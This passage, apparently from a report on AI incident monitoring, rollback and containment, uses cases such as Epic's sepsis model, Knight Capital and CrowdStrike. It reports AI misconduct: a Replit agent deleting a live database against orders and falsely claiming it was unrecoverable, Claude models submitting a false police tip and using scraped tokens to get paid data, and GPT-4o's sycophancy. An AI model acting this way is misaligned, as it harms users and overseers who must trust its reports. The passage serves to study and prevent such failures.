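A monitor can also fail when the event it is meant to detect is common. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested a widely used model from Epic, an American maker of hospital record systems, meant to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They applied it to the records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, of which 2,552, or about 7 percent, involved sepsis.

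At the alert threshold used in the study, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 18 percent of the total. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so 88 percent of the alerts were false. The model also missed two-thirds of all sepsis cases. In 183 of the 843 cases it caught, doctors had not given antibiotics promptly, so they could have learned something new from the alert.

The main problem was that the model distinguished poorly between patients with and without sepsis, not that sepsis is rare. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would score the patient with sepsis higher 63 percent of the time. Chance would give 50 percent, and Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent.

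These numbers come from a single health system, and Epic has since overhauled the model, so they don't describe the current version. They are still a good reason to check models locally. Epic could not have found the fault from its own test results, but the hospital could find it by comparing the scores and diagnoses it already had.

### Faults that people report

Automated monitoring still leaves many faults for people to find. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024, including hundreds of thousands of incidents in generative AI services such as Azure OpenAI. People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3 percent of the generative AI incidents, and automated monitors detected the rest. In a comparison group of the same size from other cloud services,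 people reported 13.7 percent.

This is partly because the services were young. Almost half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. The monitors were also less varied, with 25.9 distinct monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors detected, compared with 74.4 in other services. The gap may have narrowed since 2024.

But the 38.3 percent figure probably understates how much the detection of harmful output depends on people, because most of the incidents were ordinary breakdowns. Among the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues examined closely, half involved slow or failing services and more than a third involved failed deployments. Only 14.5 percent involved bad output, such as nonsense answers or a broken content filter, and users often had to point these out. The records also omit any fault that neither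 a person nor a monitor noticed.

The type of fault also explains why 11.0 percent of the monitors' alerts were false, compared with 99 percent in the chatbot example. Breakdowns are easy to detect in the data. One of Microsoft's monitors, for instance, raises an alert when more than 4 percent of calls to a service fail within an hour, but there is no similar count for bad medical advice.

Generative AI incidents took longer to bring under control than incidents in other services, averaging 1.12 time units compared with 0.65. The study omits the real units because of Microsoft's policy. It also did not measure how long each incident went unnoticed, which someone designing a monitor would most like to know.

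An organisation that depends on reports has to make reporting easy. Participants at the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, and people who don't know they can report a problem won't report it. In the hospital, a button beside the suggested rank could attach the software version, the time and the record, so the nurse would need to add only a sentence.

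People who don't use a system also need a way to report problems, because it can still affect them. For example, a patient's daughter may notice that her father waited four hours with a stroke, but she won't have a login to report it. Public databases can also alert a deployer to faults that have already hurt someone elsewhere. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collects cases from the news, and the AI Incident Database also accepts reports from the public, but harm that never reaches the press is easily missed.

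### Sorting alerts and keeping evidence

Someone has to work out which alerts and reports are real, judge how serious those are and send each to a person who can act. Three levels of seriousness would be enough for the triage assistant. If a patient may be in danger now, the alert goes by phone to the senior doctor on duty. If a pattern such as a sudden rise in low ranks could lead to harm, the quality analyst looks at it the same day. Everything else waits for a weekly meeting.

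The lowest severity level needs some protection from neglect. At Microsoft, low-severity incidents often stayed open for long periods because they did little damage. An organisation's near misses are likely to be at this level. In AI terminology, an *incident* is an event in which a system caused harm, and a *near miss* is one in which it could have caused harm but did not. When a nurse corrects a dangerous rank given by the assistant, that is a near miss. Ten near misses in a month may come from a single fault that will kill a patient when a tired nurse accepts the assistant's rank.

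Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk fields systematically collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" covers only harm that has occurred, so a provider that logs only what the law requires it to report will have no record of near misses, which are its best early warnings.

Alerts also have to reach the right team. When people reported generative AI incidents at Microsoft, engineers transferred 14.3 percent of them to a different team, compared with roughly 9 percent of the incidents that monitors detected. The difference is partly because a monitor's alert names the failing service. Incidents with a troubleshooting guide also ended sooner. Guides may be more common for familiar faults, which are easier to fix, but they take little effort to write.

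Evidence can disappear while people are still deciding whether an alert matters. Before anyone restarts or updates the system, someone should save the relevant logs, the system's exact version and settings, and the instructions it was working under. Sidhu and colleagues recommend also keeping records of who approved recent changes, which risks the organisation had accepted and which safeguards were supposed to be in place. If a hospital's AI assistant harms a patient, for example, an investigator without these records may learn what the assistant did but not why the hospital allowed it.

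When several companies' servers handle a single request, their logs may be scattered and their clocks may not match. If the companies agree in advance to give each request a shared reference number, investigators can use it to match up the log entries.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a tip form on the Philadelphia police's website about unsolved murders, writing as someone who might have information about a case. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

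In an automated test, Claude made up example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carried them out. Its instructions barred actions such as logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude's tip described a sighting of someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing sample content rather than trying to deceive anyone.

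An Anthropic AI model sent Philadelphia police a fake murder tip. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it, so this was a near miss. The department still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

The police had the tip in their records, but the sender had left the name and contact fields blank, so nothing connected it to an AI company. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the department was unaware of the incident until Anthropic got in touch. Only Anthropic, which had the transcript all along, could have recognised what had happened.

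Anthropic was already searching its transcripts for a different problem during those weeks. On 23 July, five days after the tip, it had begun to review its cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) puts the number of test runs at more than 141,000. The earliest incidents Anthropic found dated from April, and the tests had run without the monitoring it normally applies to released models.

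By September the search had grown to 481 million transcripts, according to the title of The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A search for break-ins is unlikely to flag a model that is allowed to be online and fills in a public form. Someone had to decide to look for unwanted form submissions, because reading more transcripts would not have solved that problem.

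The other cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October were similar. In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the final step of a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. In another, Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to get public data that normally cost money. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

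These were internal tests and uses, which is probably one reason monitoring lagged. But monitoring should start as soon as a system can affect outsiders, even if its release is months away.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also introduced measures to detect and block the behaviour in most evaluations and internal agent use of its frontier models. In Anthropic's tests, these measures blocked every case in its report. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because Anthropic already knew about those cases, and METR judged in October that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. A harder test would use unfamiliar cases planted by people who did not design the monitor. Developers will also have to repeat such tests for each new model, since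 the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

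## Changing, rolling back or withdrawing a deployed system

When monitoring reveals a fault, an organisation can return the system to an earlier version. It can also block a single user, slow the system down, remove a feature or forbid a particular use, and leave the rest of the service running.

### From blocking one user to a full shutdown

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, lists such measures for developers of the most capable models. A *deployment correction* is a restriction that a developer places on a model already in use. Much of the paper's procedure is borrowed from how security teams handle computer break-ins. The table gives the paper's five classes of correction and, in the last column, applies each to the hospital's triage assistant.

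| What the correction limits | Examples | In the hospital (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block particular users, or keep access only for an approved list | Only senior nurses see the suggested ranks |
| Frequency | Cap the requests per hour, the number of users or the number of applications built on the model | The assistant ranks no more patients an hour than a nurse can check |
| Capabilities or features | Filter outputs; stop customers from training the model further; limit how far it can act alone | The screen hides any suggested rank of 4 or 5 |
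| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications; cut off tools such as web browsing | Nurses rank children without the assistant |
| Everything (shutdown) | Take the model off the market, cut its power, destroy it, or forbid its return until an independent review | Nurses rank everyone on paper |

O'Brien and colleagues treat rollback mainly as a fallback for customers who lose access to the newest model. They warn that a developer may also have to withdraw earlier versions if it can't tell whether going back to them would solve the problem. An earlier version was often trained on much the same data with similar methods, so a team should check it for the same fault before relying on it.

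### Choosing a correction

The choice of measure depends mostly on how much the team knows about the cause. If three accounts are misusing a chatbot, blocking them may end the problem without affecting other users. If the harm grows with volume, as it does with mass-produced disinformation, a cap on requests reduces it even before the team knows who is responsible. Filters suit dangerous outputs that are recognisable, such as the genetic sequence of a virus.

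Narrow measures are risky when the cause of a problem is unclear. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers get past a model's filters faster than the company can repair them. The company considers keeping access open for approved customers, but decides that the attackers could break into those accounts, and removes the model for everyone. It is usually safer to start with a broad restriction and narrow it as the team learns more. The exception is a system whose absence would hurt people, such as one that helps dispatch ambulances.

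The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. A needless filter annoys some users for an hour, but a needless shutdown can break customers' products and make managers hesitate the next time one is needed. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest a low threshold for mild corrections and a high one for severe ones.

*Containment* stops the harm from spreading, while *remediation* removes its cause. Containment can be quick and crude, but remediation may require retraining, and the team then has to test that the repair worked and caused no new faults.

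In 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, restricted where its cars could drive before it had a fix for a software fault. The fault could let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed, so Waymo restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes. According to its recall report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June, began updating the cars on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The restriction was the only protection at first, because the remedy was still being developed when NHTSA acknowledged the recall.

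Waymo dealt in a similar way with cars that might slow down and then drive into standing water. By 20 April, all of them had tighter weather limits and new maps, though engineers were still working on the final fix (NHTSA, 2026). In October, Anthropic decided on a similar restriction, cutting off live internet access for its internal evaluations. These measures can work even when engineers have misunderstood a fault, as long as they know where it occurs.

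### What has to exist beforehand

To roll back a system, a team needs a copy of the old model and the instructions, settings, filters and surrounding software it ran with. It also needs enough computing capacity to run the old version for all users. A hospital whose supplier hosts the model can keep none of this itself, so its contract should state how long the supplier will keep each version available and how quickly it can restore one.

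The old version must also work with everything that has changed since. Suppose the hospital's new intake form uses the code 7 for "under 12 years old", but the old assistant was built when 7 meant "seen and discharged". If staff restore the old assistant but keep the new form, the assistant will send children to the back of the queue. Changes to a database or to an agent's tools can cause similar problems. Staff can find these problems by restoring the old version in a test copy of the current system before each release.

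Gradual release limits how many people a fault can affect. In an invented example, a service handles 1 million conversations a day, and its new version gives a harmful answer in one of every 10,000. Staff recognise the fault after ten harmful answers, then need two days to confirm it and restore the old version.

| Share of conversations on the new version | Harmful answers per day | Days until staff recognise the fault | Harmful answers before the rollback is complete |
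|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 30 |
| 100% | 100 | 0.1 | 210 |

Ten people receive a harmful answer before staff recognise the fault, whatever the size of the release. In the two days after that, a small release exposes fewer people to harmful answers. But it also produces evidence more slowly. A 1 percent stage lasting only two days would yield about two harmful answers, and the new version would probably look safe.

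An automatic trigger can shorten the delay. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, the developer's system cuts off all but a few essential customers when users mark more than 3 percent of answers as unsatisfactory. They recommend automatic triggers where people would be too slow, and manual ones for faults that no threshold covers. But a trigger has to measure the harm or something close to it, and one based on satisfaction ratings will miss a fault that users enjoy.

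The same scenario shows why the authority to stop a system has to be in writing. The fault begins at 1 a.m. By 5 a.m. the security team has worked out that something is hijacking customers' requests, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team's leader orders a full shutdown without them because the written plan allows it.

Several people can share the authority to stop a system. Any worker on Toyota's production line can pull a cord to stop it, and Amazon lets customer support staff withdraw a product after reports of defects. Giving more people this authority leads to more unnecessary stops, so sharing it suits systems that can be paused with little disruption. The hospital could reasonably let any nurse on the shift switch the triage assistant off, but require a named doctor's approval to switch it back on.

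People who depend on the system need something to use in its place, such as an older model, ordinary software or trained staff. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to agree on fallbacks with safety-critical customers in advance and to contact those customers first. Contracts should permit corrections and exempt emergencies from any guarantee of continuous service, since a developer penalized for every hour offline has a reason to bring back a dangerous model. For some uses, such as the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, O'Brien and colleagues think it may be better to limit the AI's role from the start than to plan a fallback.

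### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI published two explanations of the episode. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out late on 29 April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May.

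Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, yet none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI released the update based on the favourable results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

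The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured approval, and people tend to approve of flattery. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI was relying on users' approval both to train the model and to check the result, so both steps had the same blind spot (a common-cause failure).

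OpenAI gives the day of each step but seldom the hour, so the elapsed times here are approximate:

| When | What happened | Time since the release began |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins to release the update | 0 |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete | 1 day |
| Friday to Sunday | Staff watch early use, internal signals and user feedback | 1 to 3 days |
| Sunday 27 April | It is clear that the model's behaviour falls short | 3 days |
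| Late Sunday night | Staff change the system prompt as an interim fix | 3½ days |
| Monday 28 April | The full rollback begins | 4 days |
| Tuesday 29 April | The rollback finishes after about 24 hours | 5 days |

The *system prompt* contains standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation. Staff can change it without retraining the model, which makes it useful for containment. OpenAI said its change to the system prompt quickly reduced much of the harm, but gave no measurements. The rollback took a day because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

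People would have had the faulty version for four days even if OpenAI had rolled it back instantly on Monday. OpenAI finished the release in about a day, before it had learned much from real use, so a slower release would probably have spared more people than a faster rollback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI has not said how many received harmful advice or acted on it.

The two explanations differ in an instructive way. In the first, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. It promised to change its training methods and system prompts, let more users test models before release, and offer a choice of personalities. In the second, OpenAI disclosed the testers' doubts and made more specific promises:

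- to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the numbers look good
- to add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- to give more weight to expert testers' judgement, and sometimes to add a trial for volunteers
- to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was dishonest about its own work, is consistent with the first of these promises. But nearly all of the promises concern what happens before a release, and OpenAI did not promise to notice a bad update sooner or reverse it faster.

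### How a rollback made Knight Capital's losses worse

Knight Capital, the trading firm that Willis and colleagues cite as a warning, tried to undo its faulty update on 1 August 2012. The attempt made matters worse. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013):

1. Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 engineers moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test the function again. From then on, Power Peg would not know when to stop.
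2. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on.
3. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked.
4. When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent out order after order without stopping.
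5. Staff searching for the fault removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Flagged orders kept arriving, so those servers began to run Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

Staff had restored the old software while the incoming orders still followed the new rules, as in the example of the hospital's intake form. They naturally suspected the newest code, since it is often to blame when a system fails on the day of a change, but they tested that guess on a live market. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the losses from growing, whatever the cause. Knight had no procedure for doing so, and the SEC concluded that its technicians needed clear guidance about when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

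Knight had some of the other safeguards in form only. It installed the code in stages from 27 July, but the exchange's programme did not start until 1 August, so the early stages could not reveal the fault. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The unwanted trades built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block further orders.

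### When the fix may not have worked

Updating the software on every machine does not prove that the fault is fixed. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars because the controls on Autopilot, which steers and adjusts speed under a driver's supervision, might not do enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) says investigators had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse played an apparent role.

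Tesla's remedy was a software update that enlarged the warnings on some models, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and required more attention from them near traffic controls away from highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings would lose Autopilot for a week. Owners could also choose a simpler way to switch Autopilot on, meant to reduce confusion about which functions were active.

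NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy in April 2024, after 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update. It explained its concerns to Tesla in *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, the agency's engineers found no difference in when the driver warnings began. The simpler switch was off by default on cars already on the road, and a driver could turn it on or off while driving.

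Twenty crashes don't prove that the update failed, since there might have been more without it. To assess its effect, NHTSA asked Tesla for the distance driven each week on Autopilot with and without the update. More than two and a half years later, the agency appears not to have published a conclusion. Tesla had installed the update on 98.8 percent of the cars by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent rate for a recall, but it doesn't show whether drivers pay more attention.

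Waymo now faces a similar inquiry. Its cars would stop for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo said it had repaired the software by 17 November 2025. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported another violation, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating further incidents there from January 2026.

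On 9 November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix had failed, because most of the violations came after the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time.

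A regulator may close an investigation without concluding that the system is free of defects. In April 2026 NHTSA closed its investigation of a Tesla feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone. Tesla had issued several software updates, and the known incidents were rare and minor. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that NHTSA expressly did not rule out a defect.

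A team can avoid much of this uncertainty by deciding, before it releases a fix, what result would show that the fix worked. It then needs the same measurement from before and after the change, and a record of how much people used the system in each period. For the triage assistant, the measurement could be the share of patients ranked 4 or 5 who later needed intensive care.

### Withdrawing a model that people rely on

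OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5. This was a product decision unrelated to the April fault. Many users objected, some because they had built their work around the older model and others because they had become attached to its manner. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, which was easy because the company had never stopped offering the model to software developers.

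The final withdrawal went more smoothly. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1 percent of users, probably hundreds of thousands of people, were choosing it each day. Some of them still protested.

A developer that discovers a serious danger has to act without giving users two weeks' notice or waiting for them to gradually stop using the model. It may also have to act against users' wishes, since the people most attached to a model may be the ones it affects most. O'Brien and colleagues expected dependence on models to make developers more reluctant to withdraw them. They compared two early cases. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people or products relied on either.

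### What a rollback does not restore

A rollback restores the software but doesn't undo what the faulty version did, and some of that can't be undone at all.

| Effect of the faulty version | After the rollback | What else is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | New advice comes from the old version; people may still follow what they read earlier | Find and warn the people who received it |
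| Errors written into records or an agent's memory | The errors remain | Correct the records, or restore them from a backup |
| Messages, purchases or trades | They still stand | Retract, cancel or reverse each one, if the other party or the market allows it |
| Leaked data | Others still have it | Change passwords and tell those affected; nobody can make the data secret again |
| Injury or death | Unchanged | Care and compensation |

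The effects of a system's actions can remain after the system is stopped, as they did at Knight Capital. When Knight's system stopped sending orders, the firm had unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of 74 others that it had to buy back. Even a perfect rollback at that point would not have changed either figure. Other investors had also traded at prices that Knight's orders had distorted, and some gained while others lost.

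Information is even harder to take back. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who gets a design for a dangerous pathogen from a model and circulates it widely. They say it is too late to contain that design, but restricting access to the model can still prevent users from obtaining more such designs.

Errors in records are easy to overlook because they cause no immediate trouble. If the hospital trains its next triage assistant on past rankings that include a month of rankings from the faulty version, the new assistant may have the same fault. Staff should therefore use the version numbers in the logs to mark every record that the faulty version produced or changed.

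The practical remedy for an agent's mistaken actions is to make its actions reversible before anything goes wrong. An agent can move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, hold emails as drafts for an hour before sending them, or place orders that its owner can cancel until the evening. Each delay allows time for monitoring to catch a mistake while it is still easy to undo. Repairing harm to outsiders needs a separate plan.

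### Models that nobody can recall

All of these corrections assume that someone controls access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude open-weight models from their framework, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for them. People who have downloaded such a model can copy and share it, and the developer can't switch the copies off. Users can also train the model further to remove its refusals, so the original safeguards may not survive.

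A developer that finds a dangerous fault in an open-weight model still has some options:

- It can delete its own copies from public download sites and ask the sites to remove others. This slows the spread but does not reach existing copies.
- It can publish a corrected version and a clear warning. Careful organisations will switch, but people who want the dangerous capability will not.
- It can ask cloud companies to stop running the model for their customers. Many users lack the hardware to run a large model themselves, so this may reduce use considerably.
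- It can end the licence, which gives it grounds to sue known users but stops nobody technically.
- It can tell those who defend the likely targets. If a model has become good at exploiting a particular software flaw, for example, repairing the flaw protects people from every copy.

None of these is a recall in the ordinary sense, so publishing the parameters calls for the same caution as any other irreversible step. A developer can first offer the model through its own servers, and publish the parameters only if months of real use reveal no serious danger. It should also test the model with its safeguards removed, since someone will probably remove them.

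Theft can put a closed model in the same position. In the scenario where attackers get past a model's filters, they learn how by using another company's model, whose parameters have leaked. One company's leak therefore defeats the safeguards of another company that kept its own model secure.

An advantage of open weights is that a deployer, such as a hospital, can run the model on its own computers, keep the exact version it tested for as long as it likes, and restore it without asking anyone. No supplier can retire the model overnight, the way OpenAI retired GPT-4o. But the hospital also takes on the work that a supplier would otherwise do, including watching for warnings about the model and deciding when to stop using it.

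### Duties to correct, withdraw or recall in the EU

Under Article 20 of the EU's AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system does not comply with the Act must immediately bring it into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. It must tell its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers and importers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities. The postponement of the Act's rules for high-risk systems should also delay these duties.

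The Act distinguishes *withdrawal* from *recall*. Withdrawal keeps a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting back, taking out of service or disabling a system that deployers already have. A single shutdown may do both for software that runs on the provider's servers, but if a system is installed in 50 hospitals, withdrawal alone would leave all 50 copies running.

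National authorities can step in if the provider does not. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. Fifteen working days is far too long for a fault like Knight Capital's, so companies still need their own triggers.

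General-purpose models come under a different rule, Article 93, which allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act defines a recall by its aim, so a provider of an open-weight model could arguably comply by telling users to stop using it and removing its own copies, even though other copies would remain in use.

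## Limiting the damage when a failure gets through

Recalls and rollbacks start only after someone notices a fault. Until then, the damage depends on what the faulty system can reach, how fast it can act and how many people rely on it. An organisation can limit all three in advance, and these limits belong in the severity row that RAND left blank in 2024.

A later RAND paper, Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), contains many possible entries for that row. Jackson assumes that AI accidents will keep happening and looks for ways people, companies and governments can keep them small.

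### Limits on what an agent can do

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to reorder supplies. The agent has to read stock levels and place orders with approved suppliers. It doesn't need to delete stock records or open patients' files, so its account shouldn't allow either. Then, if the agent misreads an instruction or an attacker hides a false one in a supplier's email, the damage is limited to ordering.

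An AI agent gets access to systems through credentials, such as passwords and digital tokens. A short-lived credential expires after minutes or hours, so a thief who copies it can't use it for long. Expiry does little to limit fast mistakes, because an agent can delete a database in seconds with a token that lasts 15 minutes. It also does little where anyone can get a new token. Search Engine Journal reports that Claude Mythos 5 found a state agency's dashboard that gave every visitor a token, and used one of those tokens to query a database without paying.

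Jackson gives the example of a hospital's agent that mistakenly enters thousands of orders for a part instead of one. A rate limit caps the number of orders per hour, and a spending limit caps their total cost. If the agent can place *r* orders an hour, each worth up to *v*, and nobody notices the fault for *t* hours, the hospital can lose at most *r* × *v* × *t*.

An agent that places one €500 order a second could spend €18 million in a ten-hour night. A limit of 20 orders an hour would cap its spending at €100,000. Adding a limit of €15,000 a day would lower the cap to €30,000, because the night spans two calendar days.

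The hospital should set these limits somewhat above its normal use. If its busiest hour last year had 12 orders, a limit of 20 leaves some room, but a named person must be able to raise it after a major accident. The ordering system has to enforce the limit, because a faulty agent may ignore an instruction to stay within it. Knight Capital had a limit too, but nothing enforced it. The system should also count all agents together, or ten copies could place 200 orders an hour.

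Jackson also recommends logging each agent's actions under its own identity, as companies do for employees. An operator can then stop one faulty agent and leave the others running. Companies should apply the same limits to agents that suppliers and customers connect to their systems. In a 2026 Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, only one in five firms already using AI said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

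### The Replit deletion

Jackson's paper includes an accident that Business Insider reported in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Although Lemkin had told it to make no more changes, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It also reported that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin tried anyway and got the records back.

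*Separation* would have kept the agent away from those records. Software teams commonly try out changes on a development copy of a system, which they keep apart from the live system that customers use. If the agent's credentials had opened only the development copy, the same command would have destroyed only test data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company was starting to separate development and live databases automatically.

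Separation doesn't prevent all damage, because somebody eventually has to apply the finished changes to the live system, and a change that worked on a small copy may still delete real records there. Backups limit the loss to whatever has changed since the last good backup. If a hospital backs up its records at midnight and an agent deletes them at 5 p.m., staff lose at most 17 hours of entries.

The hospital needs older versions of its data as well as a continuously updated copy on a second machine, because the second machine will copy the deletion too. The older versions must be stored where the agent's credentials can't reach them, and staff should practise restoring them without the agent's help. If Lemkin had believed his agent when it said the data couldn't be restored, he would not have used a working backup.

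### CrowdStrike: 78 minutes to withdraw, days to repair

The best-documented recent example of damage from a release to everyone at once is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which was not an AI failure. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a faulty configuration file for Falcon, its program that watches customers' computers for attacks. The file crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows devices, according to a Microsoft estimate cited in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The crashes caused major disruption at hospitals, airlines and other organisations.

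The times in CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) show that the company withdrew the file quickly. The later figures come from its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). A "sensor" is the copy of Falcon on one computer.

| Event | Time since the release |
|---|---|
| CrowdStrike releases the file (04:09 UTC) | 0 |
| CrowdStrike withdraws it (05:27 UTC) | 78 minutes |
| More than 97 percent of Windows sensors are online | 5.8 days |
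| About 99 percent are online | 10.8 days |

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but those that had already crashed couldn't restart, and someone had to repair each one by hand. Getting back to about 99 percent took 200 times as long as withdrawing the file. The percentages cover all Windows sensors, including those on computers that never crashed, so they don't show what share of the crashed computers was working again. But CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gives the usual weekly variation as about 1 percent, so 99 percent was close to normal.

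CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither safeguard applied to the faulty file, which was a type of update meant for responding quickly to new attacks, so customers with an older version of Falcon could still receive it. For this file, CrowdStrike had relied on an automatic check, which had a bug, and on the success of earlier updates of the same kind.

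If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1 percent of the computers and waited 78 minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, assuming it noticed the fault equally fast. The other 99 percent would have waited a little over an hour for protection against new attacks, which is usually an acceptable delay. CrowdStrike has since promised to release these updates in stages and give customers more control.

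A first stage that short would have been enough only because crashes are obvious immediately. Catching subtler faults, such as slightly worse medical advice, requires a longer one.

### Giving defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview

Gradual release can also give people time to strengthen their defences. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and offered it only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. The first group included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this "differential access", in which defenders get a capability before the public does.

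The restriction gave defenders time to find and repair flaws, so that a comparable model would do less damage if attackers eventually got one elsewhere, which the restriction could not prevent.

How much time defenders gained depends on how far ahead the model was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined the results of about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 at exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. The 90 percent confidence interval is three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend, so Anthropic's lead over its closest rival may have been closer to four months than seven. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found an improvement over earlier models, especially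 in multi-step simulated attacks.

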